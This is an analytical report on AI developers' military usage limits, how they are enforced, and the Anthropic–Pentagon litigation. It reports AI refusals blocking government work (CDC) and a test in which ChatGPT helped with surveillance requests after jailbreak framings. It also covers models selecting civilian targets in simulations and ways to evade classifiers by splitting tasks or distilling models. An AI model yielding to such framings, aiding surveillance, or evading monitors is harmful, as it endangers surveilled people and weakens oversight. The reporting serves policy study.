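US law restricts the government more tightly when it demands personal information from a phone company than when it buys similar information from a data broker. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a long record of a customer's movements. According to Just Security, the Court reasoned that such records reveal a person's political, religious and sexual associations, and that people can still expect privacy in them even though they are commercial records. But *Carpenter* concerned records that the government had demanded, and agencies have treated purchases as a separate matter. Amodei states that they can buy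 detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He adds that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged the privacy concerns and that members of both parties in Congress oppose the practice.

AI changes what an agency can do with these purchases. A broker's file might contain billions of location points without names. An analyst could identify one phone's owner from where the phone is overnight, and a model could do much of this for a whole city and combine the results with other records. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, raised this concern in a court brief supporting Anthropic. The brief covers the breadth of the Pentagon's data collection and the dangers of AI surveillance tools.

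Purchased data also seems to have been a central point in the talks with Anthropic. People briefed on the talks told The New York Times that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude on bulk unclassified commercial data about Americans, including location and browsing records. Anthropic was reportedly willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but wanted a binding promise about the commercial data. If this account is right, the two sides disagreed about a specific and probably legal practice as well as about principles.

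### A file on 100,000 residents

Suppose a Pentagon office buys six months of phone location records for 100,000 residents of an American city. It has a model match the phones to public social media accounts and write a short profile of each resident, covering where they sleep, which meetings they attend and what they post about the government. The office obtained all the data legally.

Anthropic's terms would forbid this project because it is large, its subjects are mostly Americans, and it closely resembles the example in Amodei's statement, in which AI assembles harmless scraps of data into a picture of someone's life. The office might describe the project as counterintelligence, which Anthropic supports, but profiling a whole city would still be a mass activity. If the office profiled only sixty residents, Anthropic could rely much less on the word "mass" to object.

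OpenAI's February terms might permit this monitoring. If it were intelligence work, the office would need a defined foreign intelligence purpose, such as finding people in contact with a foreign government. Whether the ban on "unconstrained monitoring" applied would then depend on what counts as a constraint. The office could require a supervisor's permission before anyone opened a profile, and argue that this constrained the monitoring even though the model had already profiled everyone.

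Under the March amendment, the same project looks like a breach, because the amendment explicitly names tracking with purchased data. The office's best defence would be that it was looking for foreign agents, that some residents aren't U.S. persons, and that it had collected data on the rest incidentally. This defence would be weak if the office had asked for a profile of every resident, but stronger if it had asked only for foreign agents and the model had produced the other profiles along the way. If the NSA ran the project, it would need a separate agreement first, assuming the affirmation OpenAI described is binding.

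If Bullock is right, Google's terms discourage the project but probably don't prohibit it. The office might not even agree that they discourage it, because the words "without appropriate human oversight and control" could apply to mass surveillance as well as to autonomous weapons. On that reading, an office with a supervisor would have done what Google asked. Google also has no right to veto a lawful decision.

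The office might later pass the profiles to immigration officers. Warren asked the companies whether their agreements prohibit using their technology to support immigration enforcement, including through intelligence sharing. The disclosed wording doesn't make the answer clear for any of the three companies.

### An officer who approves a target every eight seconds

In a second case, a model reads drone footage, intercepted messages and old strike reports, and ranks 300 possible targets abroad. An officer looks at each entry for eight seconds, forty minutes in all, and approves every one. Aircraft then strike the targets.

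Anthropic's weapons limit, as Amodei defines it, would allow a model to propose targets for human approval, because a person makes the final decision and the model doesn't carry out the attack. Anthropic has never claimed that the phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" covers such proposals, though it might sound broad enough to.

OpenAI's text leads to the same answer because the model doesn't "independently" direct a weapon and an officer approves each high-stakes decision. The testing requirement might apply if the ranking software were part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon could call the software a planning tool.

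Google's language comes closest to addressing the problem, since it mentions target selection and calls for appropriate oversight. An eight-second review might not count as appropriate. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, warns that the phrase doesn't necessarily require a human between the identification of a target and the order to fire, according to The Decoder. If so, even an eight-second review would be more oversight than the text requires.

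As far as the public has seen, none of the three texts sets a minimum review time or lists what the officer must check. A contract could require the officer to view the original footage, compare the location with a list of protected sites and record a reason for each approval. These requirements would slow the process, and the Pentagon would probably resist them, but they would address the quality of the decision as well as whether a person is involved.

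If the system instead fires at whatever the model ranks highest, with no officer involved, that use would breach Anthropic's terms. Under OpenAI's terms, it would depend on whether Pentagon policy required human control of that particular weapon. OpenAI says its cloud hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons anyway, because they would need a model running on the weapon itself. Google's agreement again contains language disapproving of this use.

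### Foreign surveillance, Maven and the Minab school

These prohibitions have never protected people outside the United States, except perhaps Americans. Amodei supports using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and OpenAI's agreement allows intelligence work with a foreign purpose. The analyst in the earlier example, who uses messages and phone locations from a foreign city to find twenty suspected couriers, would not breach any of the three companies' military terms, even if the analyst did the same for all two million inhabitants. Existing law might still restrict the project.

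The prohibitions didn't stop the military from using Claude to propose targets. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude, running in Palantir's Maven Smart System, was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign. According to Biddle, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude for "target identification" even after Hegseth's ban. The military has not published records showing how much any particular strike depended on the model.

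Anthropic appears to have accepted at least some operational uses. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treats it as undisputed that Amodei later told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use. The court's account doesn't identify the operation or the executive's concern.

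On the first day of the war in Iran, a US airstrike hit a school in Minab and killed 120 children. Biddle reports that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei in June whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he did not know. Given the reports about Maven, Claude may have been involved, but those reports concern the campaign as a whole and don't establish that Claude helped select the school.

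Even if investigators found that Claude had proposed the school as a target, this alone would not show that the Pentagon had breached Anthropic's terms. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not have covered a strike that an officer had approved, and the ban on mass surveillance of Americans would not have applied. The strike might still have violated the law of war, which applies whether or not the military used AI.

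## Can the developer see or stop a forbidden use?

A developer's technical ability to enforce a written limit depends largely on whose computers run the model. Amodei said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the Minab strike, and he was probably telling the truth, because the Pentagon runs Claude on networks that Anthropic can't see into. A developer that hosts its own model can see much more of how it is used, while one that publishes the model's weights sees nothing after the download.

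### Five technical safeguards

In refusal training, which takes place before release, the developer collects requests that the model should decline, pairs them with suitable refusals, and adjusts the model's parameters until it tends to decline similar requests. This tendency is part of the model, so it remains even on a network with no outside connection. But rewording a request or training the model further can defeat it, and the developer doesn't hear about a refusal unless another system reports it.

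A classifier runs alongside the model and scores each prompt or answer on how likely it is to break a rule. Its operator chooses a threshold, and the system blocks or flags anything that scores above it. The operator can update the classifier without retraining the model, or switch it off.

Logs record who asked for what, and when. A single request to work out where a phone is kept overnight could come from the phone's owner, but 4,000 such requests from one account in a week probably don't. Human reviewers can then read the material found through the classifier and the logs. In government work, the reviewers may need security clearances, and the contract may restrict what they can read, as GSA's March draft would have done.

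The developer can close an account or disable a service, but this stops only future requests, and standard federal contracts limit a supplier's right to do it.

These measures have caught people using models on a developer's own servers. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) reports that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China. The users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that would find human rights demonstrations on social media and report them to the Chinese authorities. They had also used it to write sales pitches for the tool, which made their purpose fairly plain. After the ban, they lost ChatGPT's help but presumably kept the tool.

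Most violations would be harder to find among ordinary work. Suppose government staff send a model a million requests a day, of which 100 are forbidden. A classifier that catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest would flag 95 violations and almost 10,000 permitted requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If the system blocked everything it flagged, it would refuse thousands of permitted requests a day. If it only flagged them, somebody would have to read about 10,000 prompts a day. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more violations.

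### Why harmless-looking steps are hard to classify

A classifier can assess only what it receives, which often doesn't include the purpose of the request. A tax inspector and an intelligence analyst might each upload a list of 500 names and ask which entries refer to the same person. If the requests are identical, the classifier has to treat them alike, so when the rules allow one and forbid the other, it will get one wrong, however well the developer has trained it.

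The rule forbids a project as a whole, but the developer might not be able to recognize that project from any single request. An analyst can deliberately split a forbidden task into steps that look innocent, and large projects also break up this way without any intent to hide them. Different people may translate messages, tidy a spreadsheet and query a database on different days, and ordinary software may do some of this work without an AI model. An integrator's product may also write the prompts itself and send the model one paragraph at a time.

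Context helps a developer recognize a forbidden use. If it knows that its customer is a tax office, it can allow name matching there and look more closely at it elsewhere. Logs that connect requests over several weeks may also reveal a project that single prompts do not. But the developer would have to keep and examine more of the customer's data, which a government agency has good reasons to refuse.

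The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had the opposite problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic adapted the service, but the government's lawyers still brought up the episode repeatedly in the 2026 lawsuit, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Overly broad safeguards can therefore slow the agency's work and lose the supplier goodwill. They also give officials an argument for removing safeguards altogether.

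### How models respond in tests

Tests suggest that general-purpose models refuse surveillance requests inconsistently. Between March and May 2026, Hussain put 110 such requests to the public version of ChatGPT without logging in. Half were plain requests, and the rest used known methods of getting round safeguards, such as presenting the task as fiction or claiming official authority. Each request ran in a fresh session, and a human reviewer read every answer.

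ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests. When Hussain repeated the 22 unsuccessful ones with a standard prefix meant to defeat safeguards, eight of them succeeded. Of the 55 requests that used such methods from the start, 40 succeeded. The two sets of 55 covered different scenarios, so the difference in their success rates doesn't measure how well the methods work.

Requests about surveillance infrastructure succeeded 80% of the time, and ChatGPT treated them as routine technical planning. In response to one plain request about licence-plate cameras across a metropolitan area, it explained how software can reconstruct a driver's route and identify vehicles that are often nearby. ChatGPT was more cautious about plain requests for automated systems that would monitor people with little human review, and helped with only two of seven. The difference may partly be that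 infrastructure requests look more like ordinary engineering, but that can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT also answered all four plain requests in a category that included social credit systems and plans for authoritarian repression.

Counting refusals can be misleading too. In one answer, ChatGPT declined to help identify or suppress political dissidents, then described how surveillance systems would identify protest organisers and map their networks. Automated judges assessed most answers well but were less reliable on borderline ones. GPT-5's judgments matched the human reviewer's on 84.5% to 92.7% of answers, depending on its instructions. One judge misclassified a remark about a technical restriction as a refusal, although the code in the answer worked. A monitoring system that relied on such judges could make similar mistakes.

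Hussain developed the prompts partly by trying them on ChatGPT, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT would help with surveillance requests in general. Some requests, such as one for a facial recognition system with many cameras, could have a lawful purpose. The public ChatGPT may also behave differently from whatever the Pentagon uses.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested the military decisions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated crises across three regions. The models acted for countries in conflict over several turns. All three selected civilian targets, in breach of the law of war, at rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models' tolerance for civilian harm also increased as the crises went on, with the average score for simulated civilian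 casualties rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

None of the study's four measures counts refusals, and a model may behave differently in a simulation than in a real operation. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. But their ordinary safety training evidently didn't stop them from choosing unlawful targets in these exercises. A safeguard against such choices would be compatible with an "any lawful use" clause, since the clause permits only lawful uses. Llama and Gemini also differed greatly, so a military buyer has reason to test models for unlawful targeting before choosing one.

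### What survives in each setting

Refusal training is built into the model, but every other safeguard needs someone to operate it. The table compares three settings: the developer's own cloud, a network run by the government or its contractor, and the user's own computers running a downloaded open-weight model.

| Safeguard | Developer's cloud | Government or classified network | Downloaded open weights |
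|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Active; the developer can replace the model | Active, but the developer may have loosened it for the customer | Active until the user trains it away |
| Classifier | The developer runs and updates it | Works only if the network's operator runs it | The user can leave it out |
| Logs | The developer can keep them, within the contract's limits | The agency or its contractor holds them | The developer receives none |
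| Human review | The developer's staff can investigate | The agency's staff can; the developer's need clearance and permission | Only the user can arrange it |
| Cutting off access | The developer can do it, though the contract may forbid it | The developer can usually only withhold later models | Impossible for copies already downloaded |

These arrangements are typical, but a contract can change them. For example, a developer could run its own service for classified work, which is roughly what OpenAI says it is doing.

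### Anthropic's view of Claude Gov

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. In its August 2026 order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot enforce its military usage policy by technical means. The policy is "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the models or read the Pentagon's prompts.

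Claude Gov's monitoring safeguard is weaker than the one in the commercial version of Claude, which can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The Claude Gov safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt. It can't block a request or affect the model's answer, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Whoever runs the platform can presumably read them, so an inspector general might be able to use them in an investigation. Without an investigation, a high score may have no consequences.

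After Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it has no further role in deployment and can't access, alter or shut down the model. It also can't patch the model, because changing its behaviour means training a replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model on prompts that imitate real work before they approve it. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. The Pentagon can therefore find refusals it doesn't want before a model enters service and press Anthropic to remove them.

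Most of the evidence for these findings came from Anthropic, which had a reason to play down its control because the government had accused it of being able to sabotage the model. The findings are probably still reliable, because the government had strong reason to contest the evidence and eventually conceded the point. They also mattered to the legal case.

Anthropic therefore has to learn about forbidden uses from others, such as contractors, journalists or the Pentagon itself. Michael's complaint was about an Anthropic executive who questioned a military use of Claude while talking to a software vendor that supports the Pentagon's operations. Such conversations may alert the company to a prominent operation but are unlikely to reveal that an office has quietly profiled a city's residents.

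### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI says it has avoided this problem by hosting the models itself, only in the cloud, and controlling the "safety stack" of technical safeguards. According to its account of the February 2026 agreement, it will not supply models with the "guardrails off" or without safety training, and it can run and update classifiers. OpenAI says this will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits.

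On paper, this position is much stronger than Anthropic's, because a classifier could block a request for profiles of 100,000 Americans and a cleared researcher could ask what the profiles were for.

"Verify" still seems too strong, because the contract forbids "intentional" domestic surveillance and a classifier only processes prompts and answers, which may not show what anyone intended. OpenAI's staff also may not see what happens to an answer after it leaves the service. The company's argument that cloud hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons seems right for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weapon with a reliable connection could in principle take instructions from a distant data centre. Preventing that use would depend on the contract and the classifiers, not on cloud hosting.

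Outsiders can't check how well any of this works. The government blacked out the contract's section on system oversight, and staff with clearances probably couldn't discuss classified misuse in public. They could presumably raise it inside the company, which could refuse further service. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violated its terms.

Nobody has settled what happens if OpenAI's safeguards block something lawful. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", yet OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack. Tillipman asks which provision controls. OpenAI might point out that the published text also makes lawful use subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon could reply that a private company's classifier is neither well established nor a reason to hold up a lawful mission. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's January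 memorandum suggests how the Pentagon would answer, because its demand for models free of usage constraints can reasonably be read to cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

OpenAI would have the advantage at first, because it runs the servers and the request would stay blocked while the lawyers argued. But the Pentagon could then demand a change or give the work to a competitor. Altman told employees he hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. OpenAI may therefore keep control of its safeguards only as long as the Pentagon finds its models good enough to put up with them.

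*How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had already asked for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil for "all lawful uses", which meant that OpenAI couldn't restrict uses it found unacceptable for moral or technical reasons. According to people briefed on the matter, the company spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment.

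### A model with "minimal refusal rates"

The disputed contract passage about "OpenAI Mission Models" that seldom refuse requests concerns refusal training more than monitoring. It appears in a list of what OpenAI would deliver, in the document that The Intercept obtained. Under the passage, OpenAI would test and refine the models on "national security problem sets", but the passage doesn't specify the problems or which requests the models should stop refusing.

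OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the final contract contains this language, but neither has released the full text. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, told The Intercept there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released records and the actual contract. He promised a full explanation, then stopped answering the reporters' questions.

The Pentagon's request for minimal refusal is easy to understand, because a military planner can't use a tool that refuses to help with targeting. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards".

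That may go too far. A model could answer almost everything while a separate classifier logged its work and blocked a few specified uses. This design would arguably suit a military customer better than a model that refused unpredictably, but protection would depend entirely on the classifier and whoever controls it. A refusal rate is also a poor target, because it counts every refusal equally. A model that refused one request in 10,000 would satisfy almost any buyer, but whether it offered any protection would depend on which request it refused.

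### How Microsoft learned about Unit 8200

Microsoft hosted the service at issue in its best-known dispute over surveillance, but it learned what to look for only from a newspaper. By spring 2025, employees were asking whether the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud and AI services to target civilians in Gaza. The company interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on clouds run by other companies.

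On 6 August, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) summarises the findings. The system had reportedly operated since 2022, taking in millions of calls a day. According to leaked documents, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. The unit reportedly used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, and intelligence sources said the calls had helped officers prepare air strikes.

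Microsoft's standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days after The Guardian's article, the company opened a formal review led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not look at the calls. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in September that the company does not access customers' content in this kind of investigation. The company's records supported parts of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

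On 25 September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. According to sources cited by Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, the company told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken its terms of service by storing the surveillance data. The ministry kept other services, including cybersecurity support. Access Now, a digital rights group, has complained that Microsoft never disclosed which services it suspended and which remained active.

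Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted, according to an extract from The Guardian's reporting published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Amazon, which didn't respond to the newspaper, is one of the two suppliers that reportedly agreed under the Nimbus contract not to restrict how Israeli agencies use their products.

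Lawfare, a publication on national security law, treats the episode as evidence that companies have "kill switches" to limit state surveillance. Microsoft showed that a supplier can cut off an intelligence agency, which Anthropic can't do with a deployed copy of Claude Gov. But Microsoft could cut off only the services it ran, and the customer could go to another provider.

The case also shows that a host can learn the scale of a customer's work without reading any content. Transcribing millions of calls takes a great deal of storage and computing, which can be seen in the billing records, though the contents of the calls can't. A small project, such as finding where twenty suspected couriers sleep, would be almost undetectable in those records. Microsoft chose not to look at the content as a matter of policy, and with good reason, because a hospital or a newspaper wouldn't want its cloud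 provider reading its files whenever someone made an allegation. But Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments.

Microsoft ended the review in June 2026, still without examining the data. The National (2026) reports that it promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts. The Decoder lists other changes, including a review of how Microsoft oversees security clearances in some countries and an anonymous reporting channel for staff. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, as cited by The Decoder, Microsoft had also investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. If it wasn't, an anonymous channel may be more useful than another classifier, because the people who knew about the project were employees who could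 have reported it.

### Open weights and the limits of a licence

Microsoft could at least disable a subscription. Meta could not cut off the researchers linked to China's military who built ChatBIT on an early Llama model, because they already had the weights. Meta would not have received their prompts, and it couldn't delete their copies of the model. It could object publicly or bring a legal claim, but neither was likely to stop a Chinese military institute.

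A licence has more effect on companies that want to keep doing business with the developer or the US government. In November 2024, when Meta opened Llama to American defence contractors, Scale AI introduced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that it had trained further for military work. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* lists the model's purposes as drafting courses of action, analysing adversaries and strategic planning. Once a contractor has retrained a model like this, the contractor and its customer decide which requests the model still refuses. Meta's influence is mostly limited to its licence terms, and it would learn of a breach only if someone reported it.

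DW reports that Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source AI, was also among the companies that signed agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks in May 2026. If the Pentagon runs downloadable weights on its own machines, it won't depend on the developer to keep the service going, and it can retrain the model to remove refusals it doesn't want. This would appeal to a military that worries about a supplier changing its mind.

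Keeping the weights private doesn't give a developer complete control either. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that withholding them is of limited use, because an adversary with ordinary access to a model can collect its answers and train another model to imitate it. The imitation would run on the adversary's own computers, where the original developer's classifiers and account bans wouldn't apply. It may perform worse than the original, and collecting enough answers could take a very large number of queries, which a developer hosting its own model might notice.

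## What happens when a supplier refuses the government's terms?

A government that dislikes a supplier's limits will normally try to negotiate them away before it tries to copy or retrain a model. The Pentagon tried this with Anthropic from autumn 2025. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon could have just bought another model, but it went further and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a company's products from its systems and contracts on national security grounds. Two federal courts have reviewed that decision and disagreed with each other.

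### From the first talks to the deadline

The talks concerned GenAI.mil, a portal where the Pentagon planned to offer Claude to its staff. The military had used Claude Gov since March 2025 under terms that included both limits, and had shown no sign that it considered them dangerous. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then given it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. But for the portal, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses".

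Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, traded emails and draft clauses from December to early March. The emails were respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. By February the disagreement was public. Hegseth had issued his "any lawful use" order, Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers were quoting people familiar with the talks.

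On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

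The two threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was too risky to use and the second that it was too valuable to lose. A negotiator may reasonably make inconsistent threats, but the inconsistency later hurt the government in court. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted.

### The orders of February and March

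At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". In the same post, he required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

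Afterwards, on Monday 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum describing the risk. The next day Hegseth signed formal determinations under two different laws. Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". A day or two later (the two courts give different dates), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and to put the ban into current and future contracts.

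Civilian agencies moved faster, acting on the president's post alone. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. State Department staff were told to cancel "everything with Anthropic ASAP".

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and one of the two designations. On 8 April a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other designation. In reaching that decision, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United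 States Department of War*.

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Anthropic was left unable to hold Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. For example, an engineering firm that designs ship parts for the Navy and bridges for a state government could keep using Claude for the bridges. Under Hegseth's post, the firm would have had to stop using Claude entirely or lose its Navy work.

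The Pentagon's own removal of Claude seems to have run late. The 180 days ended at the start of September, but Vincent reported that officials expected to finish moving classified work by October. Meanwhile, the government had become interested in Mythos, a newer model that Anthropic announced in April for defensive cybersecurity. News reports in the court record indicate that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it that month.

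### Two laws with different definitions

Congress wrote the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, when it worried that hostile states might tamper with the electronics in military systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both require an official to determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The laws differ mostly in who can pose a risk and what that person might do.

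| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology products that agencies use |
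| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require advance notice | Before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |

### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

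Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. In her analysis, Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had not made those statements.

Lin relied largely on the government's own words for the first step. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

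The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without saying so publicly. Lin rejected this partly because the government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed, which implied that signing would not have removed the danger. Some evidence supports the government's reply. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied the threat to the contract term. But Amodei had already been stating his views publicly for weeks, and Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record from before the talks became public.

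She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Michael's memorandum was based on the mistaken claim that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, which Anthropic could easily have corrected. Michael repeated the claim in a declaration on 17 March but left it out of his next declaration a week later.

The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a later version of Claude before delivering it. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. The worry is reasonable, since a buyer can't inspect billions of parameters for a hidden fault, but it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude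 was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that only the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic still distinguished it from other developers.

Lin read "adversary" and "subvert" in the statute as referring to covert acts, which do not include openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees did not discuss less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The Pentagon's own regulation assigns such assessments to its intelligence under secretary.

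The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin found that the president's order telling agencies to stop using Anthropic's products was retaliatory, but held that Anthropic had not shown that the order exceeded his constitutional powers.

### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They read the statute's words "any person" as not limited to enemies. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's design by training it to decline certain tasks, and that Claude denies the customer a function when it declines. In their view, this is enough to make Anthropic's conduct manipulation under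 the statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as having no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The judges noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. These cases probably included the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Lin gave that episode little weight.

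The majority also relied on the dispute over Claude's use in a military operation, which it said had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. According to media reports in the record, the dispute was connected to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

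Anthropic argued that it has no kill switch for a model it has already delivered. The majority answered that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber" and will want new versions, which Anthropic trains. This is fair, because a military that never updated its models would soon fall behind. Lin had considered the same risk but gave it less weight, because the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to put it into service.

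The majority was also more forgiving about procedure. Hegseth had cited urgency to skip advance notice. The judges held that any error had done no harm, because Anthropic received the Pentagon's reasons on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth rejected its arguments on 3 June. They accepted that he could make "a clean break" with Anthropic without first examining every contractor's use of Claude. They agreed that Anthropic's advocacy is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on regulation.

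The two rulings can both be right about the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 definition. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the government's motive, because both courts considered much the same events and the same memorandum by Michael. Lin was also judging the two social media posts, which contain the most hostile language, and this may explain part of the difference.

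### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

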